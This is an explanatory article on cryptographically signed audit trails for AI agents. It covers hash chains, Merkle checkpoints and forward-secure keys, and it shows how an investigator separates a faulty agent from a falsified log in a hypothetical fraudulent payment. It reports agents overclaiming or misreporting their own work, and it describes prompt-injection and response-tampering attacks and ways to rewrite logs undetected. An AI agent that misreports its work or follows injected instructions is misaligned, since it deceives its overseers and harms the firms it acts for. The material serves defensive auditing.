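# Compromised AI agents and signed audit trails: telling a faulty agent from a falsified record

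## What a signed audit trail is and how it is checked

An audit trail is a record of what a person or system did that someone else can examine later. Banks and hospitals keep audit trails of who moved money or opened a file, and companies that use AI agents now keep them too. An agent here is a language model plus the software that lets it act through tools and messages. It can answer a customer, run code or order a payment, often without a person approving each step. If an agent causes damage, the audit trail may be the only detailed record of how it happened.

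Many of these trails are cryptographically signed, and each entry also contains a link to the one before it, so that later changes can be detected. An investigator who finds a harmful entry still has to determine whether the agent is faulty or the record is falsified. The agent is faulty if it really sent the harmful message, whether through its own error or because someone manipulated it. The record is falsified if it differs from what happened because someone invented, altered or left out an entry. How much a signature helps depends on which component made it, which bytes it covers, and what the auditor can compare it with.

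### One payment, from model to log

In a hypothetical case, a firm's AI purchasing agent reads invoices and pays suppliers through the firm's bank. Its log contains a signed entry ordering a payment of 48,000 euros, but the supplier says the account in the order is not its own.

The model in this agent only turns text into text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, a harness whose model is Claude. Tools are programs with defined arguments that the harness can run, such as a web search or, here, a payment order.

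Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe the loop that joins these parts. When an invoice arrives, the harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, any relevant memory and the invoice itself. The model returns structured text naming the payment tool and its arguments, an amount and an account number. The harness parses this text and runs the tool, which sends the order to the bank. The harness then adds the bank's reply to the list of messages and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its limit.

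The model never contacts the bank or writes to the log itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists dispatching tool calls and logging every step among the harness's jobs. The signing key that people call the agent's key must also be kept in software outside the model, commonly in the harness. When it is kept there, the same component carries out the payment, describes it in the log and signs that description.

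The recorder, the component that writes entries into the trail, can also be a separate system. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that intercepts each tool call and records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. *AGTP-LOG* (2026) is a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. In its design, the platform that operates the log signs the entries with a key the agent does not control. The auditor, who may be a person or a program, did not see the payment go out and works later from the log file, the public keys and whatever outsiders have kept.

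### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, called its hash or digest. The most common one, SHA-256, gives 256 bits, which programs usually print as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and anyone can compute it without knowing a secret. Changing one digit of an account number in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Someone who has kept only a document's hash can therefore check later whether a document they are given is the same one.

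Changing any byte of an entry changes its hash, so two programs must write the same entry identically before they hash it, down to the order of the fields. For this reason, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft format for agent logs, allows only one way of writing out each entry.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer hashes the entry and computes the signature from the hash and a private key, without which nobody can produce a valid signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that entry, and the check fails if the entry has changed since it was signed.

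### A four-entry chain

Signatures on separate entries leave a gap. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, points out that an operator can delete or reorder individually signed records, and each survivor still verifies. The usual remedy is a hash chain, in which every entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(entry N−1)

Here is the purchasing agent's session as a chain, with the entries in plain words and the hashes invented and cut to four characters.

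| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry, stored inside | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Session starts | none | 3a7f |
| 2 | Order: 48,000 euros to account ending 7731 | 3a7f | c41e |
| 3 | Bank's reply: accepted | c41e | 59d7 |
| 4 | Session ends | 59d7 | 0fa8 |

Suppose someone later replaces the account number in entry 2 with the supplier's real one. The auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets 8b02, but entry 3 still contains c41e, so the comparison at entry 3 fails. The links from entry 1 to 2 and from entry 3 to 4 still hold, so the auditor can also tell where the record was altered.

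A more careful forger also updates the later entries. They write 8b02 into entry 3, which changes its hash to e613, then write e613 into entry 4, whose hash becomes 77c4. Now every link matches. By the timings in Sharif's draft, recomputing a chain of ten thousand entries would take about a second. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a screening system for genome-editing plans, acknowledges that an adversary with administrative control can rewrite the hash-chained log in its own release from any chosen point and recompute the rest. A plain chain catches accidents and intruders with limited access, but it gives no protection against whoever runs the machine.

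Signatures expose the rewrite if the forger lacks the private key. The old signature on entry 2 does not match the new bytes, and the signatures on entries 3 and 4 fail too, because they also cover the stored hashes, which the forger changed. A log can have this protection without a signature on every entry. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a scheme in which a server signs the opening entry and the final hash of a session. The final hash depends on everything before it, so its signature covers the whole sequence.

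Someone outside the firm who has kept a copy of the last hash can also detect the rewrite, because their copy is 0fa8 and the rewritten file ends in 77c4. This check works even if the forger has the key.

A chain is weakest at its end, because there is no later entry to check the last one against. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and the bare chain detected all of them except those to the final event. Cutting several entries off the end can also go undetected. Entries 1 and 2 alone form a valid chain, so an auditor who receives only those two cannot tell that the bank's reply ever existed. Ali and colleagues therefore let the verifier supply an entry count and the last hash, both stored outside the log.

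### Checkpoints, timestamps and Merkle trees

An outside copy of this kind is a checkpoint, a short digest of the record so far, held or published by a party who cannot be made to change it. In Mih's format, the log's operator signs a statement giving the number of entries, a digest of them all, the same two values from the previous checkpoint, and the time. An outside party, called a witness, confirms that the new checkpoint extends the last one it accepted, then keeps or countersigns it. The witness sees no entries, so the firm's business stays private. Mih says that a witness run by the log's operator counts only as a replica. The last witnessed checkpoint does not protect entries written after it.

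A trusted timestamp is a simpler form of outside evidence. The recorder sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token binding that hash to the current time. The token proves that the hashed data existed in that form by then, but not how much earlier, a point *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes about outside commitments in general. An entry stamped at noon may describe an event from nine o'clock, or one that someone made up at 11:59. Sharif puts the time needed at 50 to 200 milliseconds per request, compared with about 2 for hashing and signing an entry, and recommends stamping entries in batches.

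Batching raises a problem of its own, because the auditor may want to check one entry without receiving the rest. A Merkle tree solves it. The standard construction comes from Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for public logs of website certificates. Hash the four entries to get a, b, c and d. Hash a and b together to get g, and c and d together to get h. Then hash g and h together to get the root:

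root = H(g, h) = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

Only the root needs to leave the firm. To show that the payment order was in the batch, the firm hands the auditor entry 2 along with a and h. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get b, combines a with b to get g, combines g with h, and compares the result with the root that the outsider kept. The extra hashes, here a and h, are the inclusion proof. With four entries this saves little, but for a million entries the proof is only about 20 hashes long. (The construction puts a different byte in front of entries and of inner nodes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.)

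The same tree can show that the firm has only added entries to the end of a log. If three more entries follow the first four, the firm supplies one hash, that of the new three-entry branch. Anyone holding the old root can combine it with this hash. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same positions.

The best place to put the root depends on whom the parties trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare a signed digest, a public log, a time-stamping authority and a public blockchain, and find that all but the blockchain require the parties to agree beforehand on whose key or server to rely on. At the fees they assumed, publishing one root for every hundred events on a low-cost network would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The firm must still produce the original entry, since no one can recover it from a root.

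### What an agent's log entry contains

Sharif's draft gives a good idea of what such an entry looks like. The current version dates from August 2026. It is not a standard: the IETF's status page for Sharif's first version, from March, lists it as an individual submission. It makes twelve fields mandatory, and for the purchasing agent's order they would hold roughly this:

| Fields | In the payment entry |
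|---|---|
| record_id, session_id | Random identifiers for the entry and the session |
| timestamp | Time of the event |
| agent_id, agent_version | The purchasing agent's unique name and software version |
| action_type, action_detail | "tool_call", with the name of the payment tool and a hash of the arguments sent to it |
| outcome | "success" (alternatives include "denied" and "escalated") |
| trust_level | L0, for an agent with no cryptographic identity, up to L4 |
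| record_phase | Whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action |
| parent_record_id, prev_hash | Identifier and hash of the preceding entry |

The log entry doesn't include the account number, because Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from the log to protect privacy. The entry holds only a hash of the payment's arguments, so an auditor has to find the payment order in some other store and confirm that it hashes to the same value. If nobody kept the order, the entry shows little more than that a payment tool ran.

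The signature is one of fifteen optional fields, which also include an outside timestamp, the name of the model, and the name of the component that wrote the entry. Sharif's worked example, a six-entry session for a transfer of 500 pounds, has no signatures. The agent may write its own log at the two lowest trust levels, but from L2 upwards a separate recorder should write it and sign with its own key. The draft's verification steps are inconsistent with this, because they call for checking every signature against the agent's key, and a separate recorder's signature would fail that check.

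The draft allows only one signature algorithm, ECDSA on the curve P-256, which is a form of elliptic curve cryptography. That choice already looks poor. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to newer algorithms because AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, according to an advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the findings on 5 December without naming the algorithms, and that they see no immediate threat to the public. Google's Chrome browser will nevertheless stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), citing the *New York Times*,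 places the weakness in elliptic curves. Anyone able to forge P-256 signatures could rewrite a log and sign it again. Hash functions do not depend on elliptic curves, so a digest that an outsider already held would still expose the change. The specification *tlog checkpoint* now recommends ML-DSA-44, one of the newer algorithms, for signing checkpoints.

### What a successful check establishes

To check a session in Sharif's format, the auditor confirms that the first entry has no predecessor, recomputes each hash and compares it with the one stored in the next entry, verifies any signatures, and checks that the timestamps never run backwards. If the entries are signed and pass every check, the auditor knows that these bytes were signed with this key, in this order. An entry is authentic if it hasn't changed since it was signed with the key it names. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing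 groups of agents, states the assumptions behind this conclusion: nobody can forge a signature without the key, nobody can find a second input for a given hash, and whoever holds the key is responsible for what is signed with it. An authentic entry may still be inaccurate, meaning that it doesn't describe what happened. The record may also be incomplete, since a signature, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes, authenticates only the entries supplied. In the purchasing case, an order for 48,000 euros to the account ending 7731 was signed with the agent's key, and it appears in the chain between the start of the session and the bank's reply. All of this can be true even if, as the supplier states, the account belongs to somebody else.

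## Six explanations for one harmful entry

An investigator has to establish more than authenticity before blaming the agent or the log for the 48,000-euro order. Five properties matter, and any one can fail while the other four hold. Each case below changes one detail of an ordinary day on which the agent pays the supplier correctly, with a manager's approval.

| Property | Meaning | How it can fail alone |
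|---|---|---|
| Authentic entry | Nobody has changed the entry since someone signed it with the key it names | A database upgrade rewrites the time in another format. The entry still describes the payment correctly, but its signature no longer verifies |
| Accurate entry | The entry describes what in fact happened | The recorder writes 84,000 instead of 48,000 and signs the mistake |
| Complete record | The record holds every event of its kind in its period | The agent also pays a second approved invoice, and the recorder crashes before logging it |
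| Authorised action | Someone entitled to approve the action, with these details, did so beforehand | The manager never saw the invoice, and the agent paid it anyway |
| Action intended by the model | The model's output called for the action, with these details | The manager has approved invoices from two suppliers. The model orders payment of one, a software bug pays the other, and the recorder logs the payment that went out |

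An action counts as "intended" here if it matches the model's output, even if a hostile invoice led the model to write the order. The investigator can compare the two without deciding whether language models have intentions in any richer sense.

A signature supports a record's accuracy only indirectly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across several organisations, has each participant sign the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the signer to that account, so the signer can't later give a different one without explanation, but it doesn't prove that the recorded actions happened.

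### Occurrence and completeness

Financial auditors have long treated two of these questions separately. According to ACCA, a professional body for accountants, the international standard ISA 315 distinguishes occurrence from completeness. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions happened and pertain to the entity. Completeness means that everything that should have been recorded was. Auditors test occurrence by tracing ledger entries back to the documents behind them. To test completeness, they start from the documents and look for the entries, since they can't find a missing entry by searching the ledger.

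In the purchasing case, the auditor tests occurrence by looking for the logged order on the bank's statement. To test completeness, they look in the log for each payment on the statement. The order for 48,000 euros could appear on the statement exactly as logged even if the agent had made ten other payments that the recorder failed to log.

The statement should come from the bank itself. The log contains the bank's reply, "accepted", but the harness received that reply and recorded it. Under *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence from the board that oversees company auditors (PCAOB), evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company ranks above the company's own records. When a company passes on electronic information from outsiders, the auditor should test whether the company modified it, or test the controls that would prevent this. A signed log entry containing the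 bank's reply is this kind of information.

### How the order could have come about

Model error is the simplest explanation. The invoice was sound and nobody interfered, but the model picked up an account number from another supplier's file. Manipulation means someone placed hostile text where the agent would read it. For example, someone might have added an instruction in tiny print to the invoice to send all payments to the account ending 7731, and the model followed it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In both cases, the model wrote the harmful order, the harness sent it to the bank, and the recorder logged it correctly.

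The order may also have changed on its way from the model to the signature. Many agents reach their model through a router, a service that offers several providers' models at one address. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the provider, so the whole exchange is unencrypted inside the router. The agent can't tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. So the model might have written the supplier's real account number, and the router might have replaced it with 7731 before the harness paid, logged and signed.

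Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built such an attack. Their relay changed a single field of the model's response, then had the same model reword the surrounding text so that the style wouldn't reveal the change. On ASB, a set of security tests for agents, the attack diverted the agent in 89.1% of tasks while the user's own task still finished, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. They also cite a survey of 428 routers on public sale, 9 of which (about 2%) injected code into responses. An investigator therefore shouldn't presume tampering, but can't rule it out from the agent's own log. They propose that the model's provider sign the fields that determine what the agent does, and that a small program beside the agent check that signature before the agent acts. If the recorder kept those signatures, an investigator could check whether the model wrote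 7731.

An intruder who has copied the agent's key doesn't need the model. They can sign an order for 48,000 euros and send it to the bank, or add a signed entry for a payment that nobody made.

The recorder may be at fault. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the records that harnesses write, distinguishes omission, rewriting and fabrication. A rewriting recorder would log 7731 although the bank received the supplier's real account number, and a fabricating one would log a payment that never happened. Omission can also mislead, for example if the agent cancelled the order a minute later and the recorder dropped the cancellation. Omission needn't be malicious. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent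 runs, 19 had records with missing calls, either for this reason or for one other.

In later alteration, someone edits a record that was accurate when it was made. The firm that runs the agent usually has the signing key, so it can sign the edited chain again. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits by auditor, substrate and evidence, and finds that only better evidence, such as a log with outside witnesses, can expose an operator who rewrites the log.

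| Explanation | Does the signature verify? | Did the payment happen as logged? | Did the model produce the order? | Evidence that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | Yes | Yes | Yes | The inputs as the agent received them, with nothing hostile or false in them |
| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | The invoice or other text that contained the hostile instruction |
| Tampering before signing | Yes | Yes | No, it wrote a different order | The provider's signature on the model's output, or the provider's own copy |
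| Stolen key | Yes | Perhaps | No | No matching model call at the provider; signs that someone used the key from elsewhere |
| False recording | Yes | No, or the log lacks something that changes its meaning | Perhaps | The bank's statement, or another independent record |
| Later alteration | Only if the forger has the key | No, or the log lacks something that changes its meaning | Perhaps | A checkpoint or copy that an outsider held before the change |

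A valid signature therefore rules out very little except editing by someone without the key. The bank's statement is more useful. If it lists a payment of 48,000 euros to the account ending 7731, nobody invented or rewrote that part of the entry. An investigator can then use the provider's copy of the model's output, if one exists, to distinguish model error and manipulation from tampering and a stolen key. The original invoice helps distinguish manipulation from plain error. More than one explanation may be true. For example, an intruder could plant the instruction in the invoice and later delete the entry that records the agent reading it.

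### Faulty agent, falsified record, or neither

If the cause is model error or manipulation, the agent is faulty. It did send the order, so the record is accurate, and the firm has to repair the agent or keep hostile text away from it. False recording and later alteration produce a falsified record, and the firm could replace the model and still have the problem.

Tampering before signing is harder to classify. The agent sent the order and someone manipulated it, so the definition of a faulty agent literally applies. But the model wrote the right account number, and an engineer who searched the model for the mistake would find none. As Luo and colleagues point out, safety training constrains only what the model generates, and the agent acts on what it receives. The payment entry is accurate, since 48,000 euros did go to 7731. If the log also has an entry for the model's output, however, that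 entry is wrong, because the recorder faithfully copied an account number the model never wrote.

If an intruder with a stolen key only added an entry for a payment that nobody made, the record is clearly falsified. If they ordered a real payment, the amount, account and time in the log are all correct, and only the agent's name is false. That could also be called a falsified record, since under ISA 315 a recorded event must pertain to the entity as well as have happened. But the usual test for falsification, in which the auditor compares the log with the bank's statement, would miss it. Because the two match, an agent that did nothing looks faulty.

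Some designs exclude this problem by assumption. *AUDITA* assumes that nobody steals keys, so whoever certified a message also sent it. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for communication between agents, a protected kernel holds the key, out of reach of the agent's application logic. The protocol therefore treats a valid signature as showing that the named agent performed the action, unless the agent's side claims that someone compromised the kernel. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would assign legal liability based on possession of the key and delegation. That may be a workable way to decide who pays, and it gives owners a reason to guard their keys. But the firm still has to find out whether to repair its agent or look for an intruder.

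### Hard cases

Suppose the bank rejected the order, but the agent received a false reply, "accepted", which the recorder logged exactly as it arrived. The entry is accurate if it says that the agent received the reply "accepted", but not if it says that the bank accepted the payment. A log is easier to defend if its entries record only what the agent received.

Dai and colleagues built a case like this. In 14 runs of a coding agent, a small program intercepted test results and changed failures into passes, so both the model and the record received the false version. A separate log of the traffic between harness and model contained the same false line and misled an AI examiner that had access to it. The researchers had also logged the test's exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system to signal success or failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs that had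 a failing result to rewrite, and gave no false alarms in 14 controls.

A model that acts on such a result is working from bad inputs, so the case is not a wrong decision on sound ones. If someone planted the result, the case belongs under manipulation, even though the text contained no instruction. If the tool broke, none of the six explanations fits well. The agent did send the harmful message and the record of it is genuine, but it is the tool that needs repair.

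An agent can also sign a false account of its own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had agents running on twelve models review sets of files and report the scope of their review. The researchers then compared each report with the transcript of the agent's tool calls, which did not require guessing whether the agent meant to deceive. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not looked at every file, even though a file counted as looked at if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed outright that the review was complete, and another 27.5% did not disclose the gap.

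These were set tasks, but the problem also occurs in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 37.24% of 435 reports contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support, though an unsupported claim may still be true. One agent reported that its fix ensured the necessary database tables would exist. It did edit the code, but the routine discarded every command because each began with a comment, and the user got the same errors.

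Suppose the purchasing agent signs the statement "I checked the account number against the supplier's file" without having opened the file. The entry is authentic and accurately records what the agent reported. The statement was intended in the narrow sense, because the model wrote it. The agent is faulty, and the false statement is itself the harmful message. But if the agent writes its own log, as Sharif's draft allows at the two lowest trust levels, this statement may be the only record of the check, and then the record is false as well. The firm can avoid this by having a separate recorder log every tool call. That log would contain no call that opened the supplier's file.

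The remaining case concerns approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a hypothetical firm that requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission issued by an authorisation server, which is separate from the agent. It must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. On 4 March 2026 the agent sends email tx-19. The server logs a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logs the delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and hash. On 6 March the agent sends tx-23, also with an attachment, to press@example.net, and the gateway logs the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, under the account of a user called Alvarez, but no grant, and the server's log has no grant that covers the email.

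So tx-23 broke the policy, and this one email contradicts a claim that every such email in March complied. That finding depends on the server's log being complete for the period in which someone could have issued the grant. For another email, tx-31, the firm had lost the server's log for the relevant hour in a storage migration, so the auditor can't decide whether the email complied.

A confirmation is a line that the agent's own software writes to report a click. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the longer process for getting a grant. The user signs in to the authorisation server, preferably with a passkey or similar, and approves the request there. The agent then proves its own identity to the server and receives a token, without handling the user's credentials. Confirmations in the agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute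 authorization", and the agent must tie them to a grant. By September 2026 an IETF working group had taken up the draft under a new name. According to the July text, mid-task approvals may need further design work.

The missing grant shows that the email was unauthorised, but not why the agent sent it. The model may have skipped a step, or a document in the folder may have contained a hostile instruction. The firm's engineers may have built a harness that treats a click as permission, in which case the agent is faulty although the model made no error. It is also possible that Alvarez never clicked, and if so, the confirmation is a false entry.

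If the purchasing firm used grants, a permission to "pay the supplier's invoice" would leave room for argument about the account ending 7731, unless the grant named the supplier's real account number. The minimum audit fields that Kasselman and colleagues require include the action requested but, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes, omit details such as the recipient. Even a grant that named 7731 would not show what the manager had understood, because the manager may have approved the number without comparing it with the one in the supplier's file. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), proving that a key's holder produced a signature is achievable, but proving that a person understood and intended the specific result is an open problem.

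## What a signature still proves after the machine or the key is taken over

If an intruder takes over the purchasing agent's server at 9:40, they can use any signing key stored there. Log entries from before and after 9:40 will then all verify with the same public key. The compromise time is the moment when an attacker gains control of the machine, the software or the key. An auditor can draw different conclusions from an entry depending on whether it was made before or after that time.

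*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) sets out what cryptography can do for logs on a machine that an attacker may take over. Once attackers control the machine, they can make it write anything into the log, and no security measure can protect those entries. Cryptography also can't stop anyone from deleting entries. It can only ensure that somebody notices, and only if the machine eventually reports to a computer outside the attacker's reach. Cryptography can therefore help protect only the entries written before the compromise. A firm that sends every entry straight to a safe computer has already protected those, so the method below is for machines that report only occasionally.

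### A key that changes with every entry

The scheme uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the same key can recompute the tag and so check the message. The machine that keeps the log shares a first secret, A(0), with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry j, the recorder then does the following:

1. Encrypt the content with a one-off key derived from the current secret, A(j).
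2. Extend the hash chain: Y(j) = H(Y(j−1), encrypted content, entry type).
3. Compute the tag: Z(j) = MAC(A(j), Y(j)).
4. Compute the next secret: A(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A(j)).
5. Erase A(j) and the encryption key.

In the earlier four-entry session, the payment order was entry 2. An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds four entries and the secret A(5). To change the account number in entry 2, they need a new tag, which requires A(2). Computing A(2) from A(5) means reversing a hash function three times. The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can compute every later secret and check every tag.

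Deleting entries doesn't work much better. If the intruder removes entry 2, the chain breaks, and they can't make new tags for entries 3 and 4. If they cut off everything after entry 1, the log needs a closing entry in second place, which again requires A(2). They can't hide the log's existence by deleting the whole file, because the trusted machine took part in opening it. They can rewrite only the newest entry, and only if they arrive after the recorder has written entry 4 but before it has erased A(4).

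All of this depends on step 5. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can erase a secret for good. If a cloud server takes snapshots of its memory, one of them may contain A(1), and anyone who finds it can rewrite the log from the first entry onwards.

Bellare and Yee (2001), in a paper whose first version also dates from 1998, formally defined this property, which is called forward integrity. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *VCT*, a paper on a system for signed chatbot transcripts: the theft of the current key should not undermine the integrity of past entries. Cryptographers usually state such a definition as a game. The game divides time into periods, each with its own key. The attacker may ask for valid tags on messages of their choice in periods 1 to t, and then receives the key for period t+1. They win if they produce a valid tag, for any period up to t, on a message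 that the recorder did not tag in that period. A scheme has forward integrity if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

The definition gives no guarantee from period t+1 onwards, because the attacker then holds the same key as the recorder. An intruder may not even want to change earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey say the main limitation of their work is that an attacker can carry on writing the log. They add that nobody can be certain from the log when the takeover happened. A successful attack may leave no entry, and a careful intruder could record a fake attack hours after the real one. An entry reading "intrusion detected, 11:15" therefore does not make the entry from 10:30 trustworthy. In a mailing-list message that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey repeated the warning that such logs work only if the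 machine is "honest when the logs are written".

The scheme is also weak in disputes, because anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, so the trusted machine could forge the whole log. That may be acceptable inside one firm, but not if the firm and its bank disagree about a payment. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) extended the method to public-key cryptography, so that outsiders can check a log without being able to write one.

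Forward-secure signatures apply the same idea to signatures in general. Itkis and Reyzin point out in *Forward-Secure Signatures with Optimal Signing and Verifying* that when an ordinary key leaks, even signatures made before the leak become untrustworthy, because the thief can sign new documents and backdate them. A forward-secure scheme keeps one public key but changes the private key at the end of each period, say each day. Each signature is tied to its period, so a thief who copies Wednesday's key can't sign for Tuesday. Itkis and Reyzin's version takes about as much computation as one of the most efficient ordinary schemes. Like the MAC scheme, it relies on the signer to erase old keys. The auditor still has to find out that the theft happened on Wednesday, or they will accept the thief's signatures for Thursday and Friday.

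A later scheme by Itkis and Reyzin also protects against forged signatures for the days after a theft. The signer updates its key with help from a separate computer, the home base. A thief who copies the signer's key can forge signatures only for the periods in which they had access to it, provided they never hold both computers' secrets at once. The purchasing agent's home base would have to run somewhere an intruder on the agent's server couldn't reach.

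### Checkpoints and the exposed window

Most agent logs use a single fixed key, or none. An intruder who has that key can rewrite every entry back to the last checkpoint. The exposed window is the time between that checkpoint and the compromise. Entries in this window were accurate when the recorder wrote them, but nothing outside the machine protects them. In the example below, an outsider received a checkpoint at 9:00 and the intruder took over at 9:40.

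| Time of entry | Fixed key, no checkpoint | Fixed key, checkpoint at 9:00 | Evolving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:30 | Intruder can rewrite it | Any change shows | Any change shows |
| 9:20 | Intruder can rewrite it | Intruder can rewrite it | Any change shows |
| 9:50 | May be false from the start | May be false from the start | May be false from the start |

Another checkpoint at 10:00 would preserve a false entry from 9:50 just as well as a true one. It would still help, because the intruder could no longer change that entry to fit what investigators find later.

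How often a machine should send checkpoints depends on how often the designer expects a break-in. If one might happen every minute, the machine should send a checkpoint at least once or twice a minute. Schneier and Kelsey call this frequency a "knob" that the designer can adjust while the system is running.

*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) combines evolving keys with checkpoints in a log for smart devices with unreliable connections. Each device sends a notary the hash and time of every entry, plus a value from a chain with forward integrity. If an intruder alters entries that the device hasn't sent yet, the chain value fails to verify and the notary records which entries are affected. The notary keeps about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, enough to locate any later tampering to within a fraction of a second. One server handled around 700,000 entries a second. The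 design assumes that the notary is honest.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each layer of protection adds in a September 2026 prototype for AI agents. They assume an attacker who takes over the agent's machine at some point and then edits, deletes or reorders log entries. The attacker may also fork the log, which means keeping two versions that begin the same way and showing them to different people.

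Every entry has eight parts, among them the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. A hash chain links the entries. After every hundred or so, the recorder closes the batch, computes its Merkle root M(t) and combines this with the value for the previous batch:

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

A separate component publishes R(t) on a public blockchain as a checkpoint. If someone later removes a whole batch, the next published value will not match the remaining records.

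The bare-chain results given earlier come from a larger test that also covered reordering, forks and the other layers. Plain logging detected nothing, and no configuration gave false alarms.

| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
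| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain detected 90% of the edits because it cannot detect a change to the final entry, one of the ten positions tested. But the chain uses no secret, so an intruder could have escaped detection by recomputing the later hashes, like the careful forger in the four-entry example. The simulated attacker evidently did not do this, since the chain detected the other edits. The Merkle method has a similar weakness. The verifier compares each entry with the hash that the recorder stored when it closed the batch, and an intruder who controls the machine could replace that hash too without being detected, unless a copy exists elsewhere.

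The fork test is closer to what a competent forger would do. A second recorder wrote the false branch, so all of its hashes were consistent. The chain and the Merkle batches missed all ten forks, but comparison with the roots already published caught them all. Protection against someone who controls the machine therefore comes from the outside copy, while the local layers mainly catch careless tampering.

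Speed is not much of an obstacle. With every layer switched on, recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. The slowest one percent took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was then preparing a batch for publication. The choice of batch size matters more:

| Events per batch | Exposed window at one event a second | Cost per 100,000 events, low-cost network | Same, on Ethereum's main network |
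|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

These prices combine measured usage on a test network with assumed fees. A program generated most of the events. The only real agent data were 38 events from five runs of SWE-agent, which the researchers used to check the speed. Many business agents also log far less than one event a second. If the purchasing agent logs forty events a day, it will take two and a half days to fill a batch of a hundred, so the firm would do better to publish on a fixed schedule.

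An intruder who controls the recorder can also extend the window by withholding the next root. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that somebody has to watch for late roots. If two roots appear for the same batch under one identity, the earlier counts as the true one and the later as evidence of misbehaviour.

### Signatures made with a stolen key

An intruder who copies the key no longer needs the firm's machine and can sign from anywhere. Neither signing nor verification takes into account who ran the program or on which computer. With some algorithms, the thief's signature on a given message is identical to the agent's. With others, each signature contains a random number, but the thief generates it the same way the agent does. Evidence of the theft therefore has to come from something other than the signature.

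Where the firm kept the key matters a great deal. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes the usual places as plain files, environment variables and the running program's memory. Any tool the agent can run has the same access to these as the agent. In early 2026, an email containing injected instructions extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes. Password-vault software helps only partly, because the key still enters ordinary memory when the program uses it. A hardware keystore is a chip or separate device that creates and stores the key and returns only signatures.

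Some hardware can also prove that it holds the key. *Aegon* (2026), a design for recording how AI agents use web content, relies on a secure chip in Android phones. The chip supplies a chain of certificates showing that the key was created in hardware, and keys created in the chip cannot leave it. An investigator with that evidence can largely set aside the possibility that the key was copied and ask which program sent the request to the chip. If the key was stored in a file instead, they have to consider everything that could read the file.

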